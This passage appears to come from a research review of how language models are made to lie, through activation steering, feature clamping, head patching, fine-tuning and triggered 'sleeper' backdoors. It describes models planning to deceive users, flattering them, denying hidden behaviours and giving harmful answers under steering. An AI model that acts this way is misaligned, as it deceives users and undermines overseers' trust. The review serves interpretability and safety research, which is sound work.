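| Towards honesty (+1.0) | 59.7% |

Steering in either direction lowers the MMLU score slightly. The first row can also serve as a test of induced lying, although Huan and colleagues do not use it that way. MMLU does not ask the model to lie, so if the vector alone made it lie, it would pick wrong answers to questions it knew, and its score should collapse. The score fell by 4.2 percentage points, and some of that drop is probably damage unrelated to lying, since steering towards honesty also lowered the score by about two points. So at half strength the direction seems to do little unless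 the prompt asks for a lie. The effect might be larger at −1.0, the strength that eliminated honest answers, but they do not give a score for it.

They also tried a setting where the model had a motive to lie but wasn't told to. It played a salesperson who had three rounds of conversation to sell a flawed product to a simulated buyer, and they scored it on honesty and sales. Steering towards honesty lowered sales, but gave a better combination of the two scores than they could get by changing the salesperson's personality in the prompt. Steering slightly towards dishonesty rarely improved the combination. It did raise sales for salespeople whose prompts had already made them very dishonest, so steering again seems to have amplified something the prompt had started.

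### Turning up features labelled "secrecy" and "deception"

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can steer one feature at a time. They usually clamp it, which means holding its activity at a chosen value $c$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \big(c - f_j(h)\big)\, w_j$$

The amount they add therefore depends on how active the feature already is, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time.

A classic example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which extracted millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on text about secrecy and discretion. Clamping it to five times its highest observed value made Claude plan to lie to the user and keep a secret, using a scratchpad where it could reason before replying. This is closer to strategic deception than a single wrong word is, because the model planned what to conceal.

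Their flattery example may be a better candidate for an induced lie. A user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" and asked what Claude thought of it. Normally Claude replied that the saying was old and well known. With a feature for sycophantic praise clamped to five times its maximum, Claude praised the user's "new saying" as brilliant. The prompt did not ask for a lie, and the normal reply shows that the model had the correct information, at least without the edit.

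These are single examples with no success rate, and five times the maximum is a level the feature never reached in the text the researchers used to measure that maximum. Still, features had some advantage over directions made from contrasting examples. Templeton and colleagues built several such directions from the same few examples they had used to find the features, and most of these directions failed to change behaviour as expected, even where clamping the feature worked. The result might have been different with hundreds of pairs.

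Features with "deception" in their labels performed poorly in a later test. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and wins if the other players elect it president. Another player demands to know its allegiance. The researchers told the model to play ruthlessly and that the game cannot detect lies. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

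They then adjusted over 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B while it played a version of the game with snails and slugs. With these features turned all the way down, the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the Slugmaster. Turning them up did not stop the lies either. The method did work for simpler topics. For example, adjusting a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them.

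DeLeeuw and colleagues were trying to prevent lies, so their result is only weak evidence about inducing them. The model was already lying, and turning up a deception feature could hardly have made it lie more. The result does undermine the feature labels. In a separate check on Gemma 2, most features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" were inactive while the model lied. The one that reliably became active was labelled as secrecy in interactions. It may be related to Claude's secrecy feature, though two features in two models are little evidence of a connection.

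### A direction that detects lies but does not produce them

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether steering could make Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model by current standards, lie on questions it normally answers correctly. To collect lies, Nyoma set up a fiction game in which some fact was wrong and told the model to stay in character. Nyoma then added the mean-difference direction at several layers and strengths while the model answered eight held-out questions.

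Adding the direction produced no lies at any layer or strength when Nyoma required a specific and plausible false answer. A looser initial test had counted all eight answers as successes because the correct word was missing, but replacements such as "Harmony" for "Mercury" and "Snowfall" for "Everest" would deceive nobody. Moderate strengths made the model say "I'm not sure", and higher ones produced incoherent text in the style of fiction. Subtracting the direction in runs in which the model lied restored no true answers.

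This test also shows a weakness in yes-or-no experiments such as the one by Wang and colleagues. When the only answers are yes and no, every wrong answer is a specific and plausible falsehood, so a derailed model that would have said "Snowfall" to an open question can appear to be lying competently.

Detecting the lies was much easier. A probe that Nyoma trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers on questions about science and history. Probes trained on one family of models also worked on others, with an average score of 0.933 (chance is 0.5). Nyoma concludes that probes can detect deception in these models, but that editing the models' activations can't produce it.

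Nyoma did not show that the same direction detects lies with a score of 0.933 and fails to cause them, because the detection scores belong to separately trained classifiers, not to the vector that Nyoma added. The classifier that worked across model families used the activations' similarities to 48 reference prompts rather than the raw activations. Steering had some success in another *Rift* experiment, on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to give false answers when it saw a trigger. Steering towards honesty raised its correct answers from an average of 7.7 to 10 out of 20.

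Every lying prompt in the pairs set up a fiction game and no honest prompt did, so the direction probably captured fiction as well as whatever it captured about lying. That likely explains why Nyoma's attempt failed and the model produced fiction-like text.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found a similar gap in five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes could distinguish the two copies' activations almost perfectly. But steering along the direction between them gave no reliable evidence that this direction causes wrong answers, and steering strongly enough to have a measurable effect also disrupted the text. The probes' accuracy fell to near chance when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions.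 There is little reason to expect a direction so closely tied to wording to control whether an answer is true.

### Why detecting and causing come apart

Whether a direction detects lying depends on the activations the model produces. Whether it causes lying depends on what later layers do with those activations. Suppose $s(h)$ measures how strongly the later layers favour "Sydney" over "Canberra" when they receive the activation $h$. For a small edit, the change is approximately

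$$s(h + \alpha v) - s(h) \approx \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla s(h)$$

The later layers are most sensitive to changes in $h$ along the gradient $\nabla s(h)$. A direction $v$ can be used to detect lies if lying and honest activations differ along it. Adding $v$ to the activations makes the model lie if $v$ has a large component along the gradient.

The direction that detects lies and the direction that causes them can be entirely different. For example, a model's activations might consist of two numbers, where the first represents whether the text is fiction and only the second affects which city the model names. If all the lies in the training pairs come from fiction, the first number is enough to detect them perfectly, but adding to it will never change the model's answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney". The same would be true if the first number were a consequence of the lie, computed after the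 model chose its answer.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found this gap in a real model, though they studied hallucination rather than lying. They asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Adding the difference between the groups made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, although one would expect it to make the model more likely to say that Norlandia does not exist.

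To find out why, they built a direction for refusal from the model's output weights. The model scores each possible next word by comparing the final activation with a vector for that word. They averaged the vectors for words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "The", which gave a direction that promotes refusal. Its cosine similarity was 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) with a detection direction built in the same way, and −0.06 with the difference in activations. Both are larger in magnitude than the 0.02 or so typical of unrelated directions in a space of this size, but they are still small, so neither detector pointed close to refusal.

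The activations clearly marked Norlandia as fake, but the output stage made almost no use of this. Near the end of the network, the model's output depends mostly on a process that copies names from the question. Converting the activation at layer 25 directly into a prediction gives about 99% to "Nor", the beginning of "Norlandia". The part of the activation along the detection direction was typically a twelfth the size of the rest, and when Galeone and colleagues removed it, the prediction barely changed. Its small effect was to push the output away from "fictional" and towards "The", which often opens an invented answer.

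The same direction can also both detect a behavior and control it. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a format for structured data, in markers called code fences. A direction made from the output vectors for an opening brace and a fence could detect when the model was about to use fences and could also stop it. At a strength of 3.5, the fences disappeared from every reply and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

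Galeone and colleagues show that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one does not predict such success. Many directions can detect the same thing, and two of their perfect detectors for invented names had a similarity of only 0.11 with each other. They propose a functional test instead, checking whether the direction that changes the behaviour also detects it. The fence direction did so almost perfectly, but the refusal direction scored only about 0.7 at separating invented names from real ones.

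They also tried to bridge the gap by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, this raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% for subtle inventions, such as a made-up treaty, and from 40% to 73% for obvious ones. The answer to only one of 55 real questions got worse. However, these results compare the rotated direction with no steering. In an earlier trial on 20 invented names, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one answer, so the rotation may have contributed little.

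The same kind of direction also induced falsehoods in Llama 3.2 1B, which normally refuses to answer questions about invented things. When Galeone and colleagues subtracted the rotated direction, the model made up answers to 80% of 15 such questions, while its answers to 15 questions about real things got no worse. The made-up answers look like lies but may be errors, because the rotated direction still consists mostly of the detection direction. Subtracting it may have removed the model's information that the things were invented.

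Causing false answers is not enough to show that a direction represents lying, either. Adding the output vector for "Sydney" and subtracting the one for "Canberra" would make a model misname Australia's capital almost every time, but this would have nothing to do with dishonesty. A direction that represents lying should both detect and cause lies across many questions whose false answers have no words in common.

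### Dishonesty or general misbehaviour

Even a direction that passes this test could represent more than dishonesty. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether adding a vector could have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts, and added that average to the original model.

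The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, most of them unrelated to code. On one of the two sets of harmful requests, it gave a coherent and harmful answer 35% of the time, while the unsteered model never did. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so fine-tuning or the size of the edit alone does not explain the result. The steered model also included less irrelevant code in its answers than the fine-tuned model did, which suggests that the vector captured the misbehaviour better than the tendency to write code.

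In one of the 16 categories, disinformation and deception, the user asks for deceptive material. A model that complies is helping the user deceive someone else and may be honest with the user, so the study doesn't measure how often the model lies. It is relevant here because it shows that a vector taken from one kind of bad behaviour can produce many others, and the same might be true of vectors taken from lies.

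The QwQ-32B transcripts fit the possibility that the vector weakens the model's restraint in general. The steered model repeatedly notes that lying would be unethical, and then often lies anyway. Wang and colleagues say that steering relaxes its ethical standards. A general loss of restraint would show up as lying here only because the prompt gave the model a chance to lie rather than to misbehave in some other way.

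Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. One is to steer QwQ-32B with the same vector and give it harmful requests that involve no lying. If it complies more often, the vector affects more than dishonesty. The other is to add the insecure-code vector to a model and ask for the capital of Australia. If the model fluently answers "Sydney", a vector can induce a false answer even when it wasn't derived from examples of lying.

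## Switching lying on and off at particular layers and attention heads

To find which parts of a model produce a lie, researchers patch or ablate particular layers or attention heads and check whether the answer changes. Steering can't show this because it changes the whole residual stream at a layer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, removing 12 of the 1,024 heads stops it from lying on request. It is less clear what those heads do, because removing a head that passes on the instruction to lie would disrupt lying as much as removing one that helps make up the lie.

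### One question, two runs

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to "Tell the truth. What is the capital of Australia?" and "Sydney" to "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" To find out whether one attention head matters to the lie, a researcher can patch it:

1. Run the honest prompt and save the head's output at each token.
2. Run the lying prompt, replacing the head's output with the saved values.
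3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and record the new probability of "Canberra".

If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.95 in the honest run, 0.05 in the lying run and 0.50 in the patched run, the patch has closed half of the gap:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{lie}}}{p_{\text{honest}} - p_{\text{lie}}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.5$$

Ablation is simpler because it needs only the lying run. But a head may never output zero in normal use, so the answer can change just because later layers receive unfamiliar input. Replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts, instead of zero, disrupts later layers less.

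Both experiments remove something from the lying run. If the lie disappears, the head was necessary for it. Showing that a head's output is sufficient for lying requires patching that output from the lying run into the honest run and getting "Sydney". A head can be sufficient without being necessary if another head can also produce the lie alone, and necessary without being sufficient if the lie requires both heads.

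A patch can also bring over more than the researcher intended. The output saved from a lying run may already contain "Sydney", so that the patch just inserts the false answer. *Representations in Motion* (2026) instead patches honest runs with mean activations from lying runs. Averaging over many questions removes nearly all trace of any single false answer but can preserve the instruction that all those runs shared.

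### Forty-six heads in Llama 2

In an early experiment of this kind, Campbell, Ren and Guo (*Localizing Lying in Llama*, 2023) asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false, with a system prompt that told it either to be honest or to lie. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama model answered correctly with a probability above 85%, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance.

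Getting the model to lie was difficult. When told to lie, it tended to start its reply with "False" whatever the statement, because it put filler words before "True". Campbell and colleagues solved this by writing the start of the reply for it, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With the best lying prompts, the model's accuracy then fell below 5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have worked out the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

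They then patched activations from the honest run into the lying run. Patching all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23, over the last 25 tokens, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Next, they left one head at a time out of the patch and tested it on 50 statements. Leaving out a head made the patch worse for only 46 of the 320 heads. Patching just those 46 raised accuracy to 83%, perhaps because patching some of the other heads reduces the effect.

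These patches show that the model needed the 46 heads to lie under that prompt. Campbell and colleagues also ran the reverse patch, putting the outputs of the same heads from the lying run into the honest run. Accuracy on scientific facts was as follows:

| Instruction to lie | Lying run | Lying run, honest heads | Honest run | Honest run, lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be a "lying, and deceitful" AI | 4.4% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 19.5% |
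| "Manipulate your user" with wrong answers | 2.5% | 78.0% | 96.2% | 18.2% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" | 2.5% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 32.7% |
| Answer "in a deceptive manner" | 8.2% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 71.1% |

The reverse patch often made an honest run give false answers. Across four lying prompts and six topics, it pushed accuracy below 50% in 14 of 24 cases. The other 10 cases all used the last two prompts. With "in a deceptive manner", the heads were necessary for lying but not sufficient, since the forward patch restored most of the correct answers about scientific facts but the reverse patch did not bring accuracy below 50% on any topic.

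Accuracy also rose with the number of tokens patched. With the first prompt in the table, patching the 46 heads at only the last token raised accuracy to 8.8%. Patching the last 10 tokens raised it to 35.2%, and patching the last 15 raised it to 70.4%. The extra five tokens probably lie near the boundary between the user's message and the reply, judging by the length of the supplied opening. Later work on another model also found much of the computation behind a lie near that boundary.

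### A reversal in the middle layers

Campbell and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones under the honest prompt, then tested them under a lying prompt. In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many were far less accurate, some as low as 10%. Accuracy that low means the probe still detects a strong signal, but the signal has changed sign. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result around layers 19 to 23.

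The reversed signal could represent truth, intent, or merely the word the model is about to write. The last possibility is hard to exclude with true-or-false questions, because a model that lies about a true statement has to output "False". Any activation that encodes its next word will therefore have the opposite sign from the one it has in the honest run.

The same pattern appears in many other models. Yang and Buzsaki (2024), in *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, used one protocol to make 20 chat models lie, from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families and with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. As in the Llama 2 experiment, the models judged statements whose truth they knew, under instructions to be honest or to lie. The activations went through three stages:

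1. Activations under the lying prompt separate from those under the honest prompt.
2. Activations for true statements separate from those for false statements.
3. The axis between true and false statements under the lying prompt rotates until it points the opposite way from the axis under the honest prompt.

One can track the third stage by computing the vector $a_\ell$ from the average activation for true statements to the average for false ones at each layer, once for each prompt, and then taking the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

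$$\cos\theta_\ell = \frac{a_\ell^{\text{honest}} \cdot a_\ell^{\text{lie}}}{\|a_\ell^{\text{honest}}\|\,\|a_\ell^{\text{lie}}\|}$$

In models that lie well, the cosine similarity between the two axes starts near 1, passes through 0 and approaches −1. In small models that fail to lie when told to, the axes stay almost parallel throughout. How far a model got through this stage reliably predicted whether it could lie.

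When Yang and Buzsaki patched the models, the few layers and heads that mattered for lying were all in the third stage. Those were also the only layers where steering reduced lying effectively. This may be because in the first stage, the prompts differ but the model hasn't yet separated true statements from false ones, so a direction extracted there probably reflects the instruction more than any lie.

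### Rehearsing a lie between the question and the answer

Huan and colleagues used the logit lens to study how a lie develops from token to token. The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activation into a prediction, as if that layer were the model's last. In the prompt, they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie and then asked it for the capital of Australia in one word.

At the question mark, the late layers confidently predicted "Canberra". The template tokens that came next are the fixed markers that end the user's message and open the model's reply in every chat. At one of these, the intermediate layers' predictions varied between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last template token, the prediction settled on "Melbourne". Only the final layer switched back to predicting the next marker, so none of these early predictions appeared in the text.

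A model also rehearses its answer when it answers honestly, so rehearsal isn't a sign of lying. The difference was in the content at the template tokens. The early "Canberra" is good evidence that the model had retrieved the truth before it lied, at least in this example.

To test whether the template tokens matter, Huan and colleagues ablated parts of the model there and scored the resulting lies, averaging over 200 examples. Zeroing the MLPs in blocks of five layers between about layers 1 and 15 made the lies much worse and often brought back the truth. They also blocked attention between particular tokens, which let them trace the information in order:

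- Around layer 10, the template tokens take in the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
- Around layers 11 and 12, they take in the words that ask for a lie, such as "lie" or "deceive".
- Around layer 13, the last token takes in the result and begins the answer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar structure in somewhat later layers.

Within these layers, only a few heads had much effect. Huan and colleagues used a greedy search to find the most important ones, starting with the single head whose removal reduced lying most, then adding the head that reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. They used questions on which the model almost always lied when told to and rarely made mistakes otherwise. Ablating 12 of the model's 1,024 heads brought the lying rate down to the hallucination rate. Ablating 20 also made the model tell the truth in a longer answer. When asked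 for a made-up account of Jeff Bezos, it had originally described a line cook from New Orleans, but after the ablation it described the founder of Amazon.

### The lie or the instruction?

Huan and colleagues define both the lying rate and the hallucination rate as one minus the probability of the correct answer. The two differ only in whether the prompt contains an instruction to lie. So after the ablation, the model answered about as accurately as if it had not been told to lie, which is what one would expect if the 12 heads carry the instruction. The attention results are even easier to explain this way, since stopping the template tokens from attending to the word "lie" partly deletes the instruction.

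They found that ablating the template tokens did little damage to honest answers, and concluded that the model uses these tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying. But a plain question doesn't require the model to change its usual answer, and "Canberra" was already available at the question mark. A fairer comparison would be an instruction that also changes the answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney" but doesn't ask for a lie, such as "When asked for a capital, name the country's largest city." If ablating the same 12 heads brought back "Canberra", the heads would be helping the model follow unusual instructions in general.

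Campbell and colleagues came close to running such a comparison. One of their prompts described a test of competence and told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, which is a rule about labels and involves no deceit. However, with the same supplied opening, Llama 2 still gave the ordinary correct answer for 81% of the scientific statements, so there were hardly any reversals to study. Their other results show that the 46 heads aren't specific to one wording, because heads selected with one lying prompt usually worked with others. But all of those prompts were requests for falsehoods, and the heads could be carrying that shared request.

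Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied models whose users insisted on wrong answers to trivia questions. Zeroing 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B made it agree with the wrong answers 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy at judging statements presented on their own barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads can't have been carrying an instruction to lie, because the models weren't given one.

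The edited model may not have been lying. The heads seem to signal that a statement is wrong, so without them the model may no longer have detected the user's mistake, even though it could still evaluate the statement in isolation. Pandey's title describes the unedited models, in which this signal is present when they agree with a false claim.

Pandey also found that, across seven models, 25% to 74% of the heads most important for this kind of agreement were among the most important for instructed lying. Shared heads are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because one head can carry different information in different tasks. When the user's claim was a matter of opinion, many of the same heads were important, but the direction involved was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

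In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Pandey's shared heads were sufficient but not necessary. Patching them restored most of the difference between two runs, but replacing their outputs with averages did not have the effect it had in a smaller model. Larger models probably have other heads that can serve the same function, so heads may contribute to a lie even if ablating them doesn't stop it.

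### The sentence where a model commits to deceiving

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, patched reasoning models that had a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. They used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in five settings:

| Setting | What counts as deception |
|---|---|
| Card game | Playing cards that don't match the rank the player announces |
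| Maze guide, paid per instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment adviser on commission | Recommending the product that is worst for the client and pays the adviser most |
| Used-car seller | Concealing a known defect |
| Job candidate | Inventing a better competing offer |

A program can label each outcome from the state of the game or sale, without a human judge. Only the card game and the job negotiation always involve a false statement. The maze label also does not separate deceit from bad navigation, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge, although the guide's prompt specifies which moves are shortest.

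The prompts aren't neutral either. The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and the car seller has to choose between an action called "disclose" and one called "conceal". These prompts are less direct than "Tell a lie", but they present deception as an option, much as the permission to lie did for QwQ-32B.

To find where a model decides to deceive, they kept the first $k$ sentences of its reasoning, generated 50 different continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If $\hat p(k)$ is that share, the effect of sentence $k$ is

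$$\Delta_k = \hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1)$$

A rise of more than 0.3, about three standard errors with 50 samples, counts as a commitment to deceive. In one example, the adviser goes back and forth between the client's interests and its commission until it concludes that "the advisor should recommend Option 2". Human readers also recognised the change. A majority of them judged 26.1% of passages to be heading for deception without the commitment sentence, and 78.7% with it.

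Such a sentence appeared in 58.2% of deceptive runs for Qwen-7B but only 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, on average somewhat past the middle of the reasoning. The patching results apply only to runs that contain one, and the mechanism could differ where the model drifts into deception gradually.

At each commitment sentence, Merrill and Srivastava took an honest continuation of the same reasoning and patched its activations into the deceptive one. They used the card game to select the smallest set of heads, doubling the size each time, that at least halved the average probability of the words in the deceptive sentence. They then tested the same heads on new card games and in the other settings. The last three columns give results outside the card game:

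| Model | Heads (share of all) | Fall in card game | Fall elsewhere | Random heads | Unrelated deceptive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

The main weakness of the instructed experiments is that a patch could work by removing the instruction to lie. This design rules that out because the honest and deceptive runs share the prompt and all the reasoning up to one sentence. The selected heads also matter in settings with very different vocabularies, since the model reasons about ranks and piles in the card game and about salaries in the negotiation.

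However, some of this effect may have nothing to do with honesty. The last column gives the results of patching in activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated runs. In GPT-OSS-20B, these lowered the probability almost as much as honest activations did, so most of the drop probably comes from disrupting the sentence. In Qwen-7B, honest activations had nearly three times the effect of deceptive ones.

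The measure is also narrow because it tracks the probability of one exact sentence. Halving the probability of each word in a 15-word sentence makes that sentence about 33,000 times less likely, but the model could still tell the same lie in other words. A stricter control would patch in a different deceptive sentence that continues the same reasoning. If this lowered the original sentence's probability just as much, the heads would be carrying information about which sentence to write, with no special role in deceiving. The same heads might also matter when a model chooses between two honest options.

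All these patches copied activations from honest runs into deceptive ones, so they test whether the heads are necessary for a deceptive sentence. Another control hints at whether they are sufficient. It added the average difference between deceptive and honest activations, taken from unrelated runs, to the selected heads. This made the deceptive sentence slightly less likely in most models, and 50.6% less likely for GPT-OSS-20B outside the card game, whereas a difference that represented deception in general would be expected to make it more likely. The heads may therefore be more useful for stopping deception than for inducing it.

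Steering gave the only direct measure of behaviour. For Qwen-7B, Merrill and Srivastava computed an honest-minus-deceptive direction from the card game and added it at the 32 selected heads while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. In each setting, they did this at ten points where the model was about to commit to deception. The share of continuations that ended in deception fell in every setting, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The effect is small, but it is better evidence of a shared signal than the patches, because the same direction worked in every setting, while each patch used an honest sentence written for that particular case. They consider the result a lower bound, since the model can still start deceiving after the steering stops.

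## Changing the weights so that a model lies

A change to the weights stays in the model, so the model keeps giving false answers in every later conversation, whereas steering and patching work only while the experimenter applies them. Fine-tuning can also make the false answers fluent and consistent, which steering rarely does unless the prompt already invites a lie. But training a model to say that Australia's capital is Sydney may erase its knowledge that the capital is Canberra, in which case the model is mistaken rather than lying.

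### How a weight edit differs from steering

Most weights sit in matrices that multiply an activation $x$ to give an output $Wx$. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt is. Adding a change $\Delta W$ to the matrix instead gives

$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

so the extra term depends on $x$. In the simplest case $\Delta W = u w^\top$, and the edit adds the vector $u$ multiplied by $w \cdot x$. If $w$ matches only the activations that occur when the user's name is Alice, the edit can push the model towards "Sydney" with Alice and leave it alone with everyone else. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning common in these experiments, learns a sum of such terms, often a few dozen, for each matrix it changes.

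Training on a false answer doesn't determine where in the model the change happens. To fit examples that give Australia's capital as Sydney, training could alter the MLPs that supply "Canberra". It could also leave them intact and add a later step that replaces their answer. The usual training objective scores only the model's words, so it doesn't distinguish between these changes. The false answer can be a lie only in the second case, where the model still retrieves "Canberra".

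### Training on false answers

The simplest way to make a model answer falsely is to fine-tune it on questions paired with wrong answers. Zolfaghari fine-tuned each copy of a model on up to 800 TruthfulQA answers, and calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" because nothing in the design shows that the models still know the correct answers.

A control makes the probes' success at telling the honest and dishonest copies apart less impressive. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets that had nothing to do with honesty. Probes told those copies apart too, with scores of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on, so fine-tuning evidently leaves a recognisable trace whatever the data. The direction between the control copies was nearly perpendicular to the direction between the honest and dishonest ones, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two signals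 differ. However, two unrelated training traces would also be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Training on wrong answers may also teach a model very little beyond the examples. *Representation Tuning* (2024) found that Llama 2 13B Chat, when fine-tuned only on the words of false answers, generalised poorly and never differed significantly from the original model. A second training objective, which pushed the activations towards a dishonesty direction, made the model much more likely to endorse common misconceptions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) similarly found that training the weights to remove a truth direction from the activations consistently lowered TruthfulQA scores. In both cases, the model could be lying or could have become worse at recognising misconceptions.

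Adding a direction at run time can have a stronger effect than building it into the weights. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), LoRA training towards honesty raised two models' scores on the MASK benchmark, but steering with a strength that rose and fell smoothly across the layers raised them more.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used a more elaborate recipe to build 13 lying models from two versions of Qwen:

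1. Write a system prompt that describes a hidden behaviour and how to deny it.
2. Have Claude 4.7 Opus generate about 2,000 questions, some that should trigger the behaviour and some that should not.
3. Have the original model answer them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 make small corrections.
4. Delete the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the corrected transcripts.

One resulting model treats every user as female. When it translates a user's sentence into French, it chooses feminine endings, citing the user's gender in its written reasoning. When asked directly whether it believes the user is male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing, then says it has no information.

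This resembles a lie much more than a memorised wrong answer does, because the model uses the information in one task and denies having it in another. But the lie began as an instruction, and the model's reasoning still reads as if it were following one ("I should deny knowing the user's gender in my text output"). Cooney and colleagues also argue that many earlier models fine-tuned to lie may not be lying, since there is limited evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say.

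### Lying only on a trigger

If a model gives false answers only when a trigger appears in the prompt, the same weights must still be able to give the correct ones. The best-known early examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2024. Zolfaghari recounts that their triggered behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In later work, simple probes distinguished the triggered state from the normal one with scores above 0.99, without any information about the trigger.

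More recent triggers can be less conspicuous. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes four fine-tuned models from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. These models give wrong answers to true-or-false questions about a passage if the prompt begins with a man's first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting, and correct answers otherwise. If such a model is reliably wrong about new passages, it must be working out the right answer and reversing it, as Llama 2 does when instructed to lie. But the triggers give it no apparent reason to deceive, so these models are a poor guide to strategic deception.

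Nyoma used a trigger in *Rift* to compare lying with merely being wrong. The design has three conditions:

- **Honest:** a "sleeper" model, trained to answer correctly without the word TRIGGER and wrongly with it, answers without it.
- **Lying:** the same model answers with the trigger.
- **Naive liar:** a separate model, trained only on the wrong answers, gives the same wrong answers without any trigger.

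The first two conditions differ both in whether the model is lying and in whether its answer is correct. The last two both produce wrong answers, so Nyoma attributes any difference between them to the sleeper's knowledge of the truth.

The measure is residual rank. At each layer, Nyoma stacks the activations for all the tokens into a matrix $H$ and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which show how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Residual rank is the share left over after the eight largest, averaged over layers:

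$$\text{residual rank} = \frac{\sigma_9 + \sigma_{10} + \cdots}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots}$$

| Model | Honest | Lying | Naive liar | Lying ÷ naive liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 | 2.29 |

Nyoma interprets the ratio of 2.1 to 2.3 as a sign of conflict between the truth encoded in the sleeper and the lie it outputs. Prompt length could explain the ratio just as well. A matrix has no more non-zero singular values than it has rows, and here each token is a row. A prompt such as "Q: What is the capital of Australia? A:" has about 11 tokens, which leaves three singular values after the top eight. If the trigger adds three tokens, six are left, and residual rank could roughly double without any conflict. The honest and naive-liar prompts have the same format and no trigger, and their residual ranks are nearly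 equal, as expected if prompt length explains the ratio.

Nyoma did control for length in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using instructed lies instead of a sleeper. Padding the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" lowered the ratio of lying to honest residual rank from 1.49 to 1.33, but all 20 lies still scored higher than their honest counterparts. So length explains part of the gap in that model, and perhaps more than the control suggests, because a repeated filler word probably adds fewer new directions than ordinary text would.

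Even with equal lengths, the trigger word would appear only in the lying condition, and the sleeper and the naive liar would have been trained differently. The experiment is also very small, with 25 training facts, 20 held-out facts and models of 117 and 345 million parameters. The naive liar may also retain the correct answers, because GPT-2 was trained on a great deal of text before Nyoma fine-tuned it, and a few wrong answers may not have erased them.

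The three-way comparison is still a good idea and would be easy to improve. One could train the naive liar on prompts that also contain TRIGGER, and add a harmless sleeper that responds to the trigger by giving the correct answer in capital letters. If only the lying sleeper had a high residual rank, neither the trigger nor conditional training would explain the high rank.

### Adding and subtracting models

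Weight arithmetic treats the effect of fine-tuning as a vector. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the list of all a model's weights and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ the list after fine-tuning, their difference is a task vector, which one can add to the original or to another model with the same architecture:

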